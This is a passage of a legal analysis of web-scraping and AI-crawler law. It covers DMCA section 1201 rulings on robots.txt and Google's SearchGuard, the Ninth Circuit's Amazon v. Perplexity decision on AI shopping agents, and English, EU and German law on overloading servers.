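Thompson's view of unjust enrichment is also hard to reconcile with *Best Carpet Values*, the decision she cited on the first part of the test, in which the Ninth Circuit held the same kind of claim preempted. Reddit can argue that its claim differs because Anthropic broke an agreement, but it pleaded unjust enrichment in case there was no agreement. If Kahn follows the New York judge, Reddit could perhaps keep the claim by asking only for the value of the server capacity Anthropic used, which would be almost nothing at a little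 over 300 visits a day.

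## Ziff Davis v. OpenAI and the SerpApi suits: ignoring robots.txt and getting past bot filters

Reddit's suit against SerpApi and Perplexity, unlike its suit against Anthropic, rests mainly on a federal law, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). A site owner who sues under section 1201 avoids two arguments that have defeated many state-law claims. The Copyright Act preempts only state law, and the owner does not have to show that a server slowed down. Congress passed section 1201 in 1998 with pirated films and software in mind. Judges in New York and California have since had to decide whether it also protects robots.txt files and bot filters, in rulings on motions to dismiss and on a request to amend a complaint.

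### Locks, and tools for getting past them

Section 1201(a)(1)(A) forbids circumventing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Section 1201(a)(2) forbids supplying a tool or service that is designed mainly for such circumvention, is marketed for it, or has little other commercial use. Section 1201(b) also restricts supplying tools, but covers those that defeat limits on what people can do with a work they can already access, such as a code that stops them from copying a film. It doesn't ban the act of defeating those limits, because the copying may itself be infringement.

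A measure "effectively controls access" if, in its ordinary operation, it requires people to apply information (such as a password), a process (such as decryption) or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. The measure does not have to be strong. In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), a New York judge rejected the argument that DVD encryption was too weak to count. Circumventing a measure means descrambling or decrypting the work, or avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the copyright owner's authority.

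Anyone injured by a violation can sue, either for actual losses or for $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention. SerpApi calculated that even the minimum, applied to Google's own count, would total $7.06 trillion, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026), which implies about 35 billion acts. If one company had got past a filter with each of the 648,861 requests that UNC's catalogue received on 4 December 2024, the minimum would be about $130 million, compared with roughly $162,000 at Ticketmaster's contract rate. A defendant would argue that passing a filter once and then sending a thousand requests is a single act. Neither SerpApi case has reached that question.

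### Ziff Davis and the sign on the lawn

Ziff Davis publishes more than 45 titles and online brands, including Mashable, CNET and PCMag. It sued OpenAI for using its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. It claimed, among other things, that OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, had ignored instructions in robots.txt files not to scrape its sites, and that this violated section 1201(a).

Judge Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, dismissed Ziff Davis's claim that ignoring robots.txt was circumvention on 15 December 2025, but let several other claims continue. He compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to the lawn. A crawler can open a page that the file puts off limits without supplying any information or going through any process. In a passage quoted on Barry Sookman's blog, Stein also held that disregarding the file was not circumvention, so the claim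 would have failed even if the file had counted as an access control.

Ziff Davis then asked to amend its complaint with stronger allegations. It said that reputable companies program their crawlers to read robots.txt first and obey it by default. It also alleged that OpenAI had publicly encouraged site owners to use the file to keep GPTBot out, but reconfigured the bot to ignore the file after employees found that compliance hindered their work. Stein refused the amendment as futile in a second *Opinion & Order* (2025), three days after the first. He reasoned that even if these allegations were true, the file affected only bots whose makers had chosen to make them obey it.

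This seems right as a reading of the statute. Anything that had kept GPTBot away was a setting in OpenAI's own software, which OpenAI could change, whereas a lock also stops people who never agreed to respect it. An owner who sets the server to refuse the crawlers named in robots.txt would have a better argument, because those crawlers would then have to get around the block.

### Robots.txt as notice

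Stein decided only what robots.txt means under section 1201. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the file's wider legal effect unsettled and reports that a search of the legal database Westlaw found only 17 cases that mention robots.txt or robot exclusion. It predicts that scrapers will cite Stein's ruling as a reason to treat the file as legally irrelevant, and suggests that the ruling casts a little doubt on whether robots.txt could be one of the "gates" in *Van Buren*. That doubt is justified, because a file that doesn't block anyone is hard to describe as a gate. In the Ninth Circuit, *hiQ* had already made a CFAA claim over public pages difficult.

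For trespass, the comparison with a lawn sign helps the owner, because a person who walks past the sign knows that the owner has refused permission, even if the sign cannot stop anyone. In *eBay*, Judge Whyte counted robots.txt among the ways eBay had refused access, though the owner of a server must still prove impairment. The file can also help a defendant, as it did in QVC's case, because QVC had not used it to set a crawl rate.

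A contract claim would still need terms of use, because an instruction to stay away offers nothing for the crawler's operator to accept. A robots.txt file that links to those terms could help show that the operator knew about them, especially if the server's logs record that the crawler fetched the file and then kept visiting.

The allegations that failed under section 1201 could help plaintiffs in such cases. If a company's engineers discussed robots.txt and reprogrammed the crawler to ignore it, the company can hardly deny that it knew owners objected. Its public advice to rely on the file could also support a claim of misleading conduct like the one Judge Thompson accepted from Reddit. But these facts would not show that the company knew it was overloading a server, which California's section 502(c)(5) probably requires.

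### Google's filter and other people's pictures

SearchGuard, which Google launched in January 2025, blocks most automated systems rather than just requesting that they stay away. When a search comes from a source Google does not recognise, SearchGuard sends the browser some code to run and checks the reply. An ordinary browser replies without its user noticing, but most automated systems cannot.

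SerpApi, a Texas company with about 42 staff, sells Google's search results to other businesses. Google says that SearchGuard blocked SerpApi at first, but that SerpApi soon found ways to pass off its automated searches as those of ordinary users. Google sued on 19 December 2025 under the bans on circumventing access controls and on tools for doing so.

Google's complaint included the cost of answering billions of automated queries. Novaknown estimates that SerpApi accounted for about 1.5% to 6.5% of Google's searches, similar to or larger than Bidder's Edge's share of eBay's traffic. But Google sued under section 1201, a copyright provision, and not for trespass, so the cost of the queries was only background.

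Chief Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the Northern District of California dismissed both claims on 20 July 2026. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* describes her two grounds. Google had not claimed copyright in its search results. It said only that they "often" came with a Knowledge Panel, a box of information beside the results that might contain a copyrighted picture licensed from someone else. She permanently dismissed the part of the case about results pages that contained nothing copyrighted, because SearchGuard was not protecting a copyrighted work on those pages.

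Where a page did contain a licensed picture, Google had to show that SearchGuard controlled access to it with the copyright owner's authority. Google argued that a licence to display a picture implies permission to guard it, but Google had alleged nothing about what its licences said. Gonzalez Rogers let Google amend this part of its claim.

The judge rejected SerpApi's other main arguments, ruling that a plaintiff need not own a copyright to sue, that disguising automated searches to get past SearchGuard can be circumvention, and that a company can violate the ban on circumvention tools without selling one. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, welcomed the result because he thought SearchGuard had little to do with copyright. He describes Google's purpose fairly, but the order did not hold that a bot filter can never qualify for DMCA protection.

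### Reddit's posts in Google's results

Eleven days later, Judge Engelmayer of the Southern District of New York considered the same filter in Reddit's suit. Reddit (2025) alleged that SerpApi and two other scraping companies opened almost three billion Google results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025, or about 210 million a day. Perplexity, which uses search results to answer its customers' questions, allegedly got Reddit's posts through SerpApi. The requests went to Google's servers, not Reddit's, so Reddit could not have complained of an overload.

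Engelmayer still found that Reddit had alleged enough injury to sue. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*, he accepted that Perplexity had less reason to buy a licence if it could get the posts through SerpApi, and that the scraping undermined Reddit's promise that users could delete what they had written.

SerpApi argued that the snippets of posts in Google's results were too short to be protected by copyright. Engelmayer replied that the rule against protecting short phrases covers names, titles and slogans, not excerpts several sentences long. He added that at least some of the snippets were plausibly creative enough to qualify.

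The defendants' more important argument was that SearchGuard could not control access to pages that any person could open. Engelmayer compared SearchGuard to a door that uses facial recognition to admit only the people who live in a house. The comparison is imperfect, since SearchGuard admits almost every human, but the test under the statute is whether a visitor must go through a process to get in, not how many visitors succeed. In *hiQ*, by contrast, scraping was probably not unauthorised access, mainly because the pages were open to the public. A bot filter may therefore support a claim under section 1201 even if it gives the owner little help under the CFAA.

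Engelmayer also distinguished between supplying a scraping tool and using one. He let the section 1201(a)(2) claim over supplying the tool proceed against SerpApi. He let the claim over the act of getting past the filter proceed against Perplexity too, because it allegedly chose the settings and ran the searches. An AI company may therefore be liable for getting past a filter even if it bought the tool from a supplier. He dismissed the section 1201(b) claim because SearchGuard does not restrict what people do with a page after they reach it.

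He did not decide whether circumvention must be connected to copyright infringement, because he thought Reddit had alleged a connection. The Ninth Circuit does not require one, but the Federal Circuit did in a case about garage-door openers. The answer could matter to an AI company that gets past a filter and then argues that training on the pages was fair use.

### How much authority the owner must give

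In July, the two judges disagreed less than the results suggest. In a passage quoted by Pixel Envy's *SerpApi's Motion to Dismiss Reddit Lawsuit Fails*, Engelmayer wrote that "the Google Decision is not to the contrary", because Google had alleged only that it had licences. Reddit had alleged that its users granted it rights over their posts, and that its agreement with Google restricted how others could use the posts and required Google to protect them. Engelmayer held that a copyright owner need only authorise access controls in general, not a particular system. He thought it impractical to expect companies to revise their licences whenever one adopted a new security method.

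Given another chance to supply the missing facts, Google filed an amended complaint on 10 August. According to *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts* (Rijo, 2026), Google dropped its arguments about Shopping and Maps and now relied on its agreement with Reddit, agreements with two unnamed companies, and its own privacy policy.

In its motion to dismiss, SerpApi (2026) objected that Google had neither produced the agreements nor quoted their terms. It argued that a duty to guard content against "unauthorized" access might require Google only to keep hackers out of its internal servers. SerpApi also said that the only pictures Google had identified were a 1921 photograph of Babe Ruth, now in the public domain, and a 1951 photograph of Willie Mays that Google had not shown to be still under copyright. It added that Google had cited no agreement in which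 Reddit's users let Reddit authorise access controls.

Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the amended complaint on 9 November, rejecting all four sources of authority. She accepted that an owner's permission need not be in a written contract, but found that the Reddit agreement did not show that copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard.

| | *Google*, 20 July | *Reddit*, 31 July | *Google*, 9 November |
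|---|---|---|---|
| Material at issue | Results pages, some with licensed pictures | Snippets of Reddit posts in results pages | Licensed material in results pages |
| Authority alleged | Licences, with no terms described | Reddit's user agreement and its agreement with Google | Reddit agreement, two unnamed partners, Google's privacy policy |
| Result | Dismissed, partly for good | Main section 1201 claims allowed | Dismissed, with leave to amend |

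The agreement between Google and Reddit was therefore part of a sufficient claim in New York but not in California. This is probably partly because Reddit could rely on its own user agreement, while Google described its deal with Reddit by quoting Reddit's complaint. But the judges also seem to differ on the law. Engelmayer was willing to infer authority for SearchGuard from a general duty to protect the posts, while Gonzalez Rogers wanted facts linking the copyright owners to SearchGuard itself. Engelmayer's approach seems more workable, since few people who post a comment or license a picture consider which bot filter should guard it, but Gonzalez Rogers's makes it harder for a platform to use other people's copyrights to protect its own business.

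Neither ruling binds the other court. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that Google had until 30 November to amend again, or the case would be dismissed with prejudice. After a dismissal, Google could ask the Ninth Circuit to review both orders. By early December 2026 there were no reports of a new complaint or an appeal. In New York, SerpApi and Perplexity would ordinarily have to wait until the end of the case to appeal, and Reddit will have to prove what its agreements allow.

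### Large platforms and small collections

Before any of the SerpApi rulings, Authors Alliance objected that protecting SearchGuard under section 1201 would make a site's legal rights depend on how sophisticated its technology is. Google can absorb automated traffic and afford to build an elaborate filter, but a small archive may have neither the spare capacity nor the filter. Under *Ziff Davis*, a robots.txt file alone would not give the archive a section 1201 claim. The group agrees with Stein about robots.txt, but argues that if the law lets owners exclude scrapers at will, a simple notice should be enough for everyone.

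The dispute over SearchGuard also raises a concern about competition. Novaknown reports that Google has closed its Custom Search service to new customers, will shut it down on 1 January 2027, and offers results from the whole web only to approved partners. If getting past SearchGuard is also illegal, a new search or AI company may have no practical way to get those results without Google's consent.

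Reddit welcomed Google's suit, and a spokesperson quoted by PYMNTS said that people who scrape "without permission or guardrails" are turning the internet's openness against itself. Reddit argues in its *Plaintiff's Consolidated Response in Opposition* (2026) that Congress let "any person injured" sue, not only copyright owners, and that its own filters and Google's separate authorized visitors from unauthorized ones. These arguments explain why a platform may use section 1201, but they do little for an archive without a filter.

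After *Reimerdes*, even a cheap filter can qualify as an access control under the statute if visitors have to pass through it, and UNC's library eventually added a browser check. A small site that cannot identify the crawler's operator might also be able to sue a company that sells a service for getting past such checks.

Copyright is the greater obstacle for many of the sites that crawlers have overloaded. Under Gonzalez Rogers's reasoning, section 1201 does not cover a filter that protects only the facts in a library catalogue. The volunteers who wrote Wikipedia's articles own the copyright in them, so the Wikimedia Foundation would need their authority for a filter. A museum that owns the copyright in its photographs and puts a browser check in front of them would have a much simpler claim than Google's, whether or not the crawler slowed its server.

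## Amazon v. Perplexity: who accesses a site when a user sends an AI agent

Most of the companies in the earlier cases had sent their own software to someone else's website, so there was little doubt about who was visiting. This is less clear with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. A shopper might ask an agent to buy a kettle, but the company behind the agent may decide every click. In Amazon's suit against Perplexity, an AI search company, the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to decide whether the user or the company "accesses" the website under the CFAA.

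### How the Assistant shopped

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer, as Chrome does, and has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers determine the next step and send back instructions, which the Assistant carries out in the browser. Only the browser contacts Amazon. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the appeals court found the clearest account of this process in a brief by EFF, Mozilla and others, and thought it consistent with what both companies had said.

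Amazon therefore received requests from its customers' own computers, under their logins. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that the company's AI products could not use the store. According to Ropes & Gray, Amazon wanted the Assistant to identify itself in the user agent string, which would have let Amazon block it, but Perplexity declined. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* recounts Amazon's allegation that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that, within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it.

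Amazon sued that November for computer misuse, under the CFAA's section 1030(a)(2) and the CDAFA's section 502(c)(7). Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon calling Perplexity's conduct a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick", but Amazon did not sue for trespass to chattels. The harms it alleged included a worse shopping experience and the cost of building systems to detect Comet's traffic.

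### The March injunction

Judge Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026, although she thought the question was close. She relied on *Power Ventures*, in which Facebook users' consent did not protect a company that Facebook had told to stay away. Amazon's customers had likewise let the Assistant into their accounts without Amazon's permission. The order barred the Assistant from the password-protected parts of the store, but the Ninth Circuit put it on hold on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

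At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers itself. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to Stockopedia. His analogy would have favoured Amazon because it resembles Judge Graber's in *Power Ventures*, which compared users' consent to a borrowed key.

### Why the court treated the user as the visitor

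The panel, including Tung, vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026. Judge Milan Smith began with *Van Buren*, which defines access as entering a computer system or a particular part of one. He first found that Perplexity's own machines did not enter Amazon's, because they never communicated with Amazon directly.

He then asked whether Perplexity entered by using the Assistant as its tool. He concluded that the user enters, with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not enter merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The Assistant does not enter either, he reasoned, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person, and the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

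The user and Perplexity both direct the Assistant, so calling it a tool does not settle whose tool it is. Smith relied partly on the rule of lenity to resolve this. If Perplexity were accessing the site unlawfully, its users could be criminally liable for helping it, and he thought Congress was unlikely to have intended that for people using a browser to shop.

Smith distinguished *Power Ventures* because the earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had spent most of its analysis on authorisation. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* adds that the facts also differed, because Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. Perplexity's closest precedent was *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a trial judge found that a browser extension did not access Meta's servers when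 it collected data that Meta had already sent to users. Smith acknowledged that the Assistant seems to do more than collect data passively. Perplexity's instructions can lead the browser to open new pages, whereas BrandTotal's extension read pages its users had opened.

Amazon's CDAFA claim failed for the same reason, but the reasoning is less convincing under that statute. California defines access to include "causing input to" a computer, and section 502(c)(7) also covers a person who causes a computer to be accessed. Smith accepted that this definition may be broader than the federal one, but held that the user was still the person accessing Amazon or causing the access. But two people can cause the same event, and if Perplexity's server tells a browser to press a button on Amazon's site, Perplexity seems to have helped cause the input that follows.

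Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm was also weak. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, but the panel found this harm abstract and thought customers who chose to use the Assistant would blame the Assistant for it. Amazon's evidence of cybersecurity risks was limited, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). Chesney had accepted that Amazon's losses met the CFAA's $5,000 threshold, and the panel did not revisit that finding.

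### What the ruling leaves open

Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, the panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its computer-misuse claims on the evidence so far. Smith wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The panel left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort and whether Amazon could withdraw authorisation from an agent that its customers had invited in. It added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

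Two of the provisions most useful against an overload, the CFAA's transmission clause and California's section 502(c)(5), do not require access. A company whose agents knocked a site offline therefore could not defeat those claims just by showing that its users accessed the site. It could still argue that the users caused the disruption, but that argument is weaker for an outage, which no single shopper would have caused or known about. Clauses (B) and (C) of section 1030(a)(5) do require access, so the ruling would help the company against claims under those clauses.

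Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case. According to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026), Amazon argued that the panel had failed to defer to Chesney's findings of fact and had weakened owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September.

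Back in the trial court, Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and that Amazon now relied on contract law. If Amazon could show that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's directly, the first step of Smith's reasoning would no longer hold.

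Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) explains that Amazon could not have used robots.txt because Muse had no user agent name to list there. Amazon has a contract to enforce because its customers have accounts, whereas a library with a public catalogue usually has only browsewrap terms.

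### From a shopper's browser to a training crawler

The ruling most helps agents like Comet's, because the user gives the task and the user's machine sends each request, often under a login the site issued to that user. These agents are also likely to add only modest load, since a browser on one computer opens pages for one person. But an agent comparing products may open forty pages where a hurried shopper would open five, so a small shop could notice the extra load if many of its customers began using agents.

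Chatbots that open a page to answer a question often work differently, as do some agents, because the AI company's server sends the request. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) cites OpenAI's description of ChatGPT's agent as using "its own virtual computer". The company would then have to persuade a court that it is still only the user's instrument, even though its own machines communicate with the website. Cooley warns developers that agents of this kind carry more risk. The panel expressly left open whether a company's control over its agent could amount to entry.

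Older cases differ on who performs an act when a customer starts it and a company's machines carry it out. In comments published with McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman cites *Cablevision*, in which customers of a remote video-recording service, not the company, made the recordings because they pressed the button. But in a 2007 case Ticketmaster won against RMG, which supplied ticket-buying software to brokers and, as Goldman understands the unclear facts, relayed their requests through its own network addresses. *hiQ* makes a CFAA claim unlikely for pages open to everyone, whoever the visitor is. The visitor's identity matters more for pages behind a login, where *Power Ventures* still applies.

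The ruling barely helps a company that crawls the web for training data, because no user has asked for the pages and the company decides which sites to visit, how fast and for how long. The crawler is a tool, like the Assistant, but the company itself uses it. The company would have to defend itself on other grounds, such as the reasoning in *hiQ*.

This conclusion may be harder to apply to crawlers that use residential proxies, which route requests through private home connections. The engineers at UNC suspected that the crawlers visiting their site did this, and an operator using such a network could say, as Perplexity did, that its own servers never contacted the site. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises operators to avoid direct connections between their systems and the sites their tools visit. Taken literally,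 that advice would favor crawler operators who route requests through other people's connections. A court would very probably still treat such an operator as the visitor, because the panel relied on users having asked the Assistant to shop. A householder whose connection carries a crawler's traffic hasn't requested the visits and may not know about them.

### Whether to presume that an agent has permission

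Wu thinks the location of the software is a poor test, because companies are moving their agents onto their own servers. Wu instead proposes asking whose purposes the agent serves. A company whose agent follows a user's directions would presumptively have the user's permission to enter, wherever the software runs. The company would lose that protection if the site showed that the company had used the visit for its own purposes, such as a separate commercial project.

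Agency law supports the presumption, since people may generally act through others within the limits of the task they delegate. *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018) also supports it. The Ninth Circuit found no CDAFA violation when a support company downloaded Oracle's files for customers entitled to them, even though it used automated tools that Oracle's terms prohibited. Wu adds that without a presumption, a website could expose an AI company to federal liability just by objecting to its agent. Amazon itself might not want that rule, because its "Buy for Me" feature makes purchases on other retailers' sites.

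Amazon responds that a business should be able to decide whether to deal with an intermediary. Its statement about Comet compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which operate openly and respect a restaurant's refusal to take part. A site also never sees the user's instruction, so it would struggle to prove that a company had gone beyond it. Wu replies that the site can examine the requests it receives and obtain the rest from the company during the lawsuit. This would be little help to an archive that cannot afford to sue.

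Goldman notes that if the law enforces every objection, ordinary users may be liable for visiting sites without researching the terms, but also that owners need some power to exclude hostile traffic, and Amazon had made its objection clear. The presumption seems the better rule for a criminal statute about entry. The customer was entitled to see the page, and neither the customer nor the agent's maker should risk prosecution because the site's owner objected to the software.

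The case for letting agents disguise themselves is weaker, because an owner whose server is close to its limit may be willing to admit agents but still need to recognise them, so that it can slow them down or ask them to return at a quieter time. Wu does not think Perplexity's alleged spoofing should defeat the presumption, because it only allowed customers' tasks to continue. A reader's permission to open a catalogue page may cover an agent that opens it for them, but the reader cannot necessarily authorise the agent to run searches faster than the catalogue can answer them.

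## DPP v. Lennon and European law: overload as a criminal offence

In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006), the High Court of Justice in England considered whether permission to send one message to a server covers millions of them. Lennon had been prosecuted for flooding his former employer, an insurance company, with email. Britain and the EU both treat deliberately overloading a server as a crime, and British law now covers some reckless overloads too. But Lennon wanted to disrupt the company's system, and the organiser in the best-known German case wanted to block an airline's website. The main European ruling on scraping, *Ryanair v PR Aviation*, did not concern server load. None of these courts decided whether an AI company commits an offence when its crawler brings down a site.

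### Five million emails

David Lennon was 16 when Domestic & General dismissed him in December 2003 after three months' work. On Friday 30 January 2004 he started Avalanche, a mail-bombing program he had downloaded, and set it to keep sending until someone stopped it. Most of the messages appeared to come from the company's human resources manager, Betty Rhodes. He sent about half a million emails, each of which went on to a list of other employees, and the servers received about 5 million. In the last few hours he changed the sender addresses to get past attempts to block him. Staff began dealing with the emails when they came to work on Monday. UNC's catalogue received a comparable volume, about 3.6 million requests, in its worst week, but Lennon's emails arrived over a weekend.

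Prosecutors charged Lennon under section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. At the time, that section made it an offence to knowingly make an unauthorised modification to a computer's contents, intending to impair the computer or hinder access to it. Adding data counted as a modification. His lawyer disputed only whether the emails were unauthorised, arguing that the company had authorised them by running a server to receive them.

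District Judge Kenneth Grant agreed in November 2005 and ruled that Lennon had no case to answer. He thought Parliament had aimed section 3 at viruses and similar programs that corrupt data, not at email. Pinsent Masons' *Denial of service attacker sentenced to curfew* reports that he considered the number of messages irrelevant.

### The limits of an open server

The High Court reversed him in May 2006. Mr Justice Jack accepted that anyone who runs a mail server normally consents to receive email, much as a householder consents to visitors walking up the path to the door. But the householder does not consent to burglars, or to having the letter box "choked with rubbish", and the company had not consented to emails meant to interrupt its system rather than to communicate with it. Jack reasoned that if Lennon had asked Rhodes whether he could email her about his dismissal, she would have said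 yes and wondered why he asked, but she would have given a very different answer if he had asked to send half a million emails.

Lennon's lawyer wanted the court to consider each email separately. If the number made the difference, he argued, nobody could say which email was the first unlawful one, and the European Convention on Human Rights forbids punishment under a law that uncertain. Jack replied that the court had to look at the conduct as a whole, because Lennon had started the flood with one action and had the same purpose throughout. In *Pulte*, the case on the American transmission offence, the Sixth Circuit later considered each call and email separately when it assessed authorisation.

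Lord Justice Keene agreed with Jack but described the limit differently. He thought an owner who leaves a server open may have consented to emails that are merely unwanted, but not to bulk emails sent "in a quantity and at a speed" likely to overwhelm the server.

Jack's limit on consent depends on the sender's purpose, so it might not cover a crawler that is only gathering text. Keene's limit fits an overloading crawler well because it depends on volume and speed. But the court did not need Keene's version to decide the appeal, since Lennon's purpose was clear, and Jack declined to define the limits of consent any further, so a later court could treat Keene's words as persuasive rather than binding.

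The prosecution also relied on the emails' false sender name. Jack held that the company had not consented to malicious emails sent in its manager's name, but he would not say that every disguised message is unauthorised, and suggested that one sent as a joke might not be. By analogy, disguising a crawler as Chrome would not necessarily make its requests unauthorised, though it could count against an operator that did so to get past a block.

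The judges decided only that the case against Lennon should continue. The prosecution still had to prove he knew he had no permission, but no court decided whether he did because he pleaded guilty in August 2006. He received a two-month curfew with an electronic tag, according to The Register's *Teen hacked e-mail server* (2006).

### Recklessness and the ignored complaint

Parliament had by then begun to rewrite section 3. MacEwan (2008), in *The Computer Misuse Act 1990*, describes the change as partly an attempt to deal with denial-of-service attacks. The new version took effect in England and Wales in October 2008. A person now commits the offence if they do an act in relation to a computer, know the act is unauthorised, and intend it to impair the computer or hinder access to its data, or are reckless about whether it will. An act can be a series of acts, which fits Jack's view that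 a flood is one piece of conduct, and the hindrance can be temporary. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

In English criminal law, people are reckless if they know of a risk and unreasonably take it. A crawler's operator can therefore commit the offence without wanting an outage or being certain of one. Section 3 requires an unauthorised act, whereas the CFAA's clause on reckless damage requires unauthorised access. Sending a request is an act whether or not it counts as access. Section 3 does not require the server to have slowed down, although prosecutors would have little reason to bring a case if it hadn't.

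If an English university library were overloaded by a crawler as badly as UNC's was, the operator could say that, until someone complained, it had believed the public catalogue was open to everyone and the servers could cope. Jack's test of imagining that the sender had asked permission first makes this less believable for extreme traffic, since few companies would expect a library to agree to 648,861 requests in a day. But the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the operator knew it was acting without authorisation, and an operator whose crawler visits millions of sites may never have thought about this one.

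As under the CFAA, a letter from the library would make the case much stronger. An operator that carried on at the same rate after the library had withdrawn permission and described the failed searches would very probably be guilty, because it would know that it had no permission and that it might take the catalogue offline again. An operator that cut its rate sharply and still caused an outage could argue that it had not taken an unreasonable risk. If the library objected to scraping but did not mention the load, its letter would help to prove that the requests were unauthorised, but not that the operator was reckless.

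The police can obtain internet provider records that a library cannot, which would help if the requests came through thousands of home connections. They would still have to trace the traffic to one operator. If that operator was a company, prosecutors would also have to show that someone whose knowledge the law attributes to the company knew about the complaints.

The Act does not give victims a right to sue, so a British owner who wants damages or an injunction has to rely on the general law. The English counterpart of trespass to chattels is trespass to goods. *Lennon* should help an owner argue that a visitor exceeded the permission implied by an open server, although it concerned a criminal statute. It is less clear that web requests interfere with a machine directly enough to count as trespass, and there is no English equivalent of *Hamidi* on how much impairment an owner must prove.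 Owners can also sue in contract if the crawler's operator accepted their terms. An owner who has invested substantially in a database may have a claim under database right, which Britain kept when it left the EU.

### What EU states must punish

An EU directive tells member states what their laws must achieve, but does not itself make anyone guilty of a crime. Article 4 of *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) requires member states to make it an offence to seriously hinder or interrupt an information system by means such as entering or transmitting data. This requirement applies only to acts committed intentionally and "without right", and states may exempt minor cases.

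A web request transmits data, so the method is unlikely to be disputed. The directive sets no numerical threshold for serious hindrance. Causing a catalogue to reject most searches for a day would probably qualify, while adding a second to its response time probably would not. Conduct is not "without right" if the system's owner has authorised it or national law permits it, according to a European Commission report in the Cyber Policy Portal's database. A crawler operator that kept to a site's published rate limit would therefore have a strong defence even if the site failed.

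The European Parliament and Council explained the other limits in the directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret it. A case may be minor if the damage is insignificant or a criminal penalty is unnecessary, and each state can decide which cases count as minor. A person who doesn't know that access is unauthorised lacks criminal intent. Breaking a site's terms of service should not lead to criminal liability if that breach is the only reason the access was unauthorised.

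A company therefore should not be criminally liable merely for scraping a site whose terms forbid it. The recital helps less if the company has overloaded the site, because the case would rest on the system's failure as well as the breach of terms. The company's lawyers might instead cite another recital, which calls for protection against foreseeable threats at a cost proportionate to the likely damage, and encourages states to hold organisations liable if they clearly fail to provide it. This does not make weak protection a defence, but it gives a library a reason to set a rate limit before asking for a prosecution.

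### The Lufthansa blockade

National laws differ in how they treat intent, and Germany's had a gap when protesters overloaded Lufthansa's website in June 2001. An activist had called on people to block the site because the airline carried people being deported. Many participants used software from the organiser that reloaded the site faster than anyone could by hand. Hoffmanns (2012) reports in *Die „Lufthansa-Blockade“ 2001* that the site received 1,262,000 requests from 13,614 addresses. For about two hours it was very slow and at times did not work. That was nearly twice as many requests as UNC's catalogue received on 4 December 2024, in about a twelfth of the time. The protest cost Lufthansa €47,867, most of it in payments to outside firms.

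In July 2005 a Frankfurt court convicted the organiser of publicly inciting coercion, an offence that requires force or a threat, and imposed a fine of €900 (*Online Demo Urteil*). The court reasoned that the mouse click was force because it kept customers off the site and cut the airline off from them. An appeal court overturned the conviction on 22 May 2006, eleven days after the ruling in *Lennon*. Fuchs (2006), in *Internet Demonstration Does Not Constitute Violence*, explains that the judges found no force because the clicks had no physical effect on anyone. They found no threat because the organiser had not offered to call off the blockade if Lufthansa stopped taking part in deportations.

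The appeal court decided only that the blockade was not coercion. It did not rule that overloading a website is lawful. In 2007 Germany extended section 303b of its Criminal Code, on computer sabotage. According to the English version in UNODC's *Base de Datos de Legislación*, the section now covers anyone who disrupts data processing of "substantial importance" to someone else by entering or transmitting data with the intention of causing damage. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, or five if the system is important to a business or public authority. The owner normally has to file a complaint before prosecutors act.

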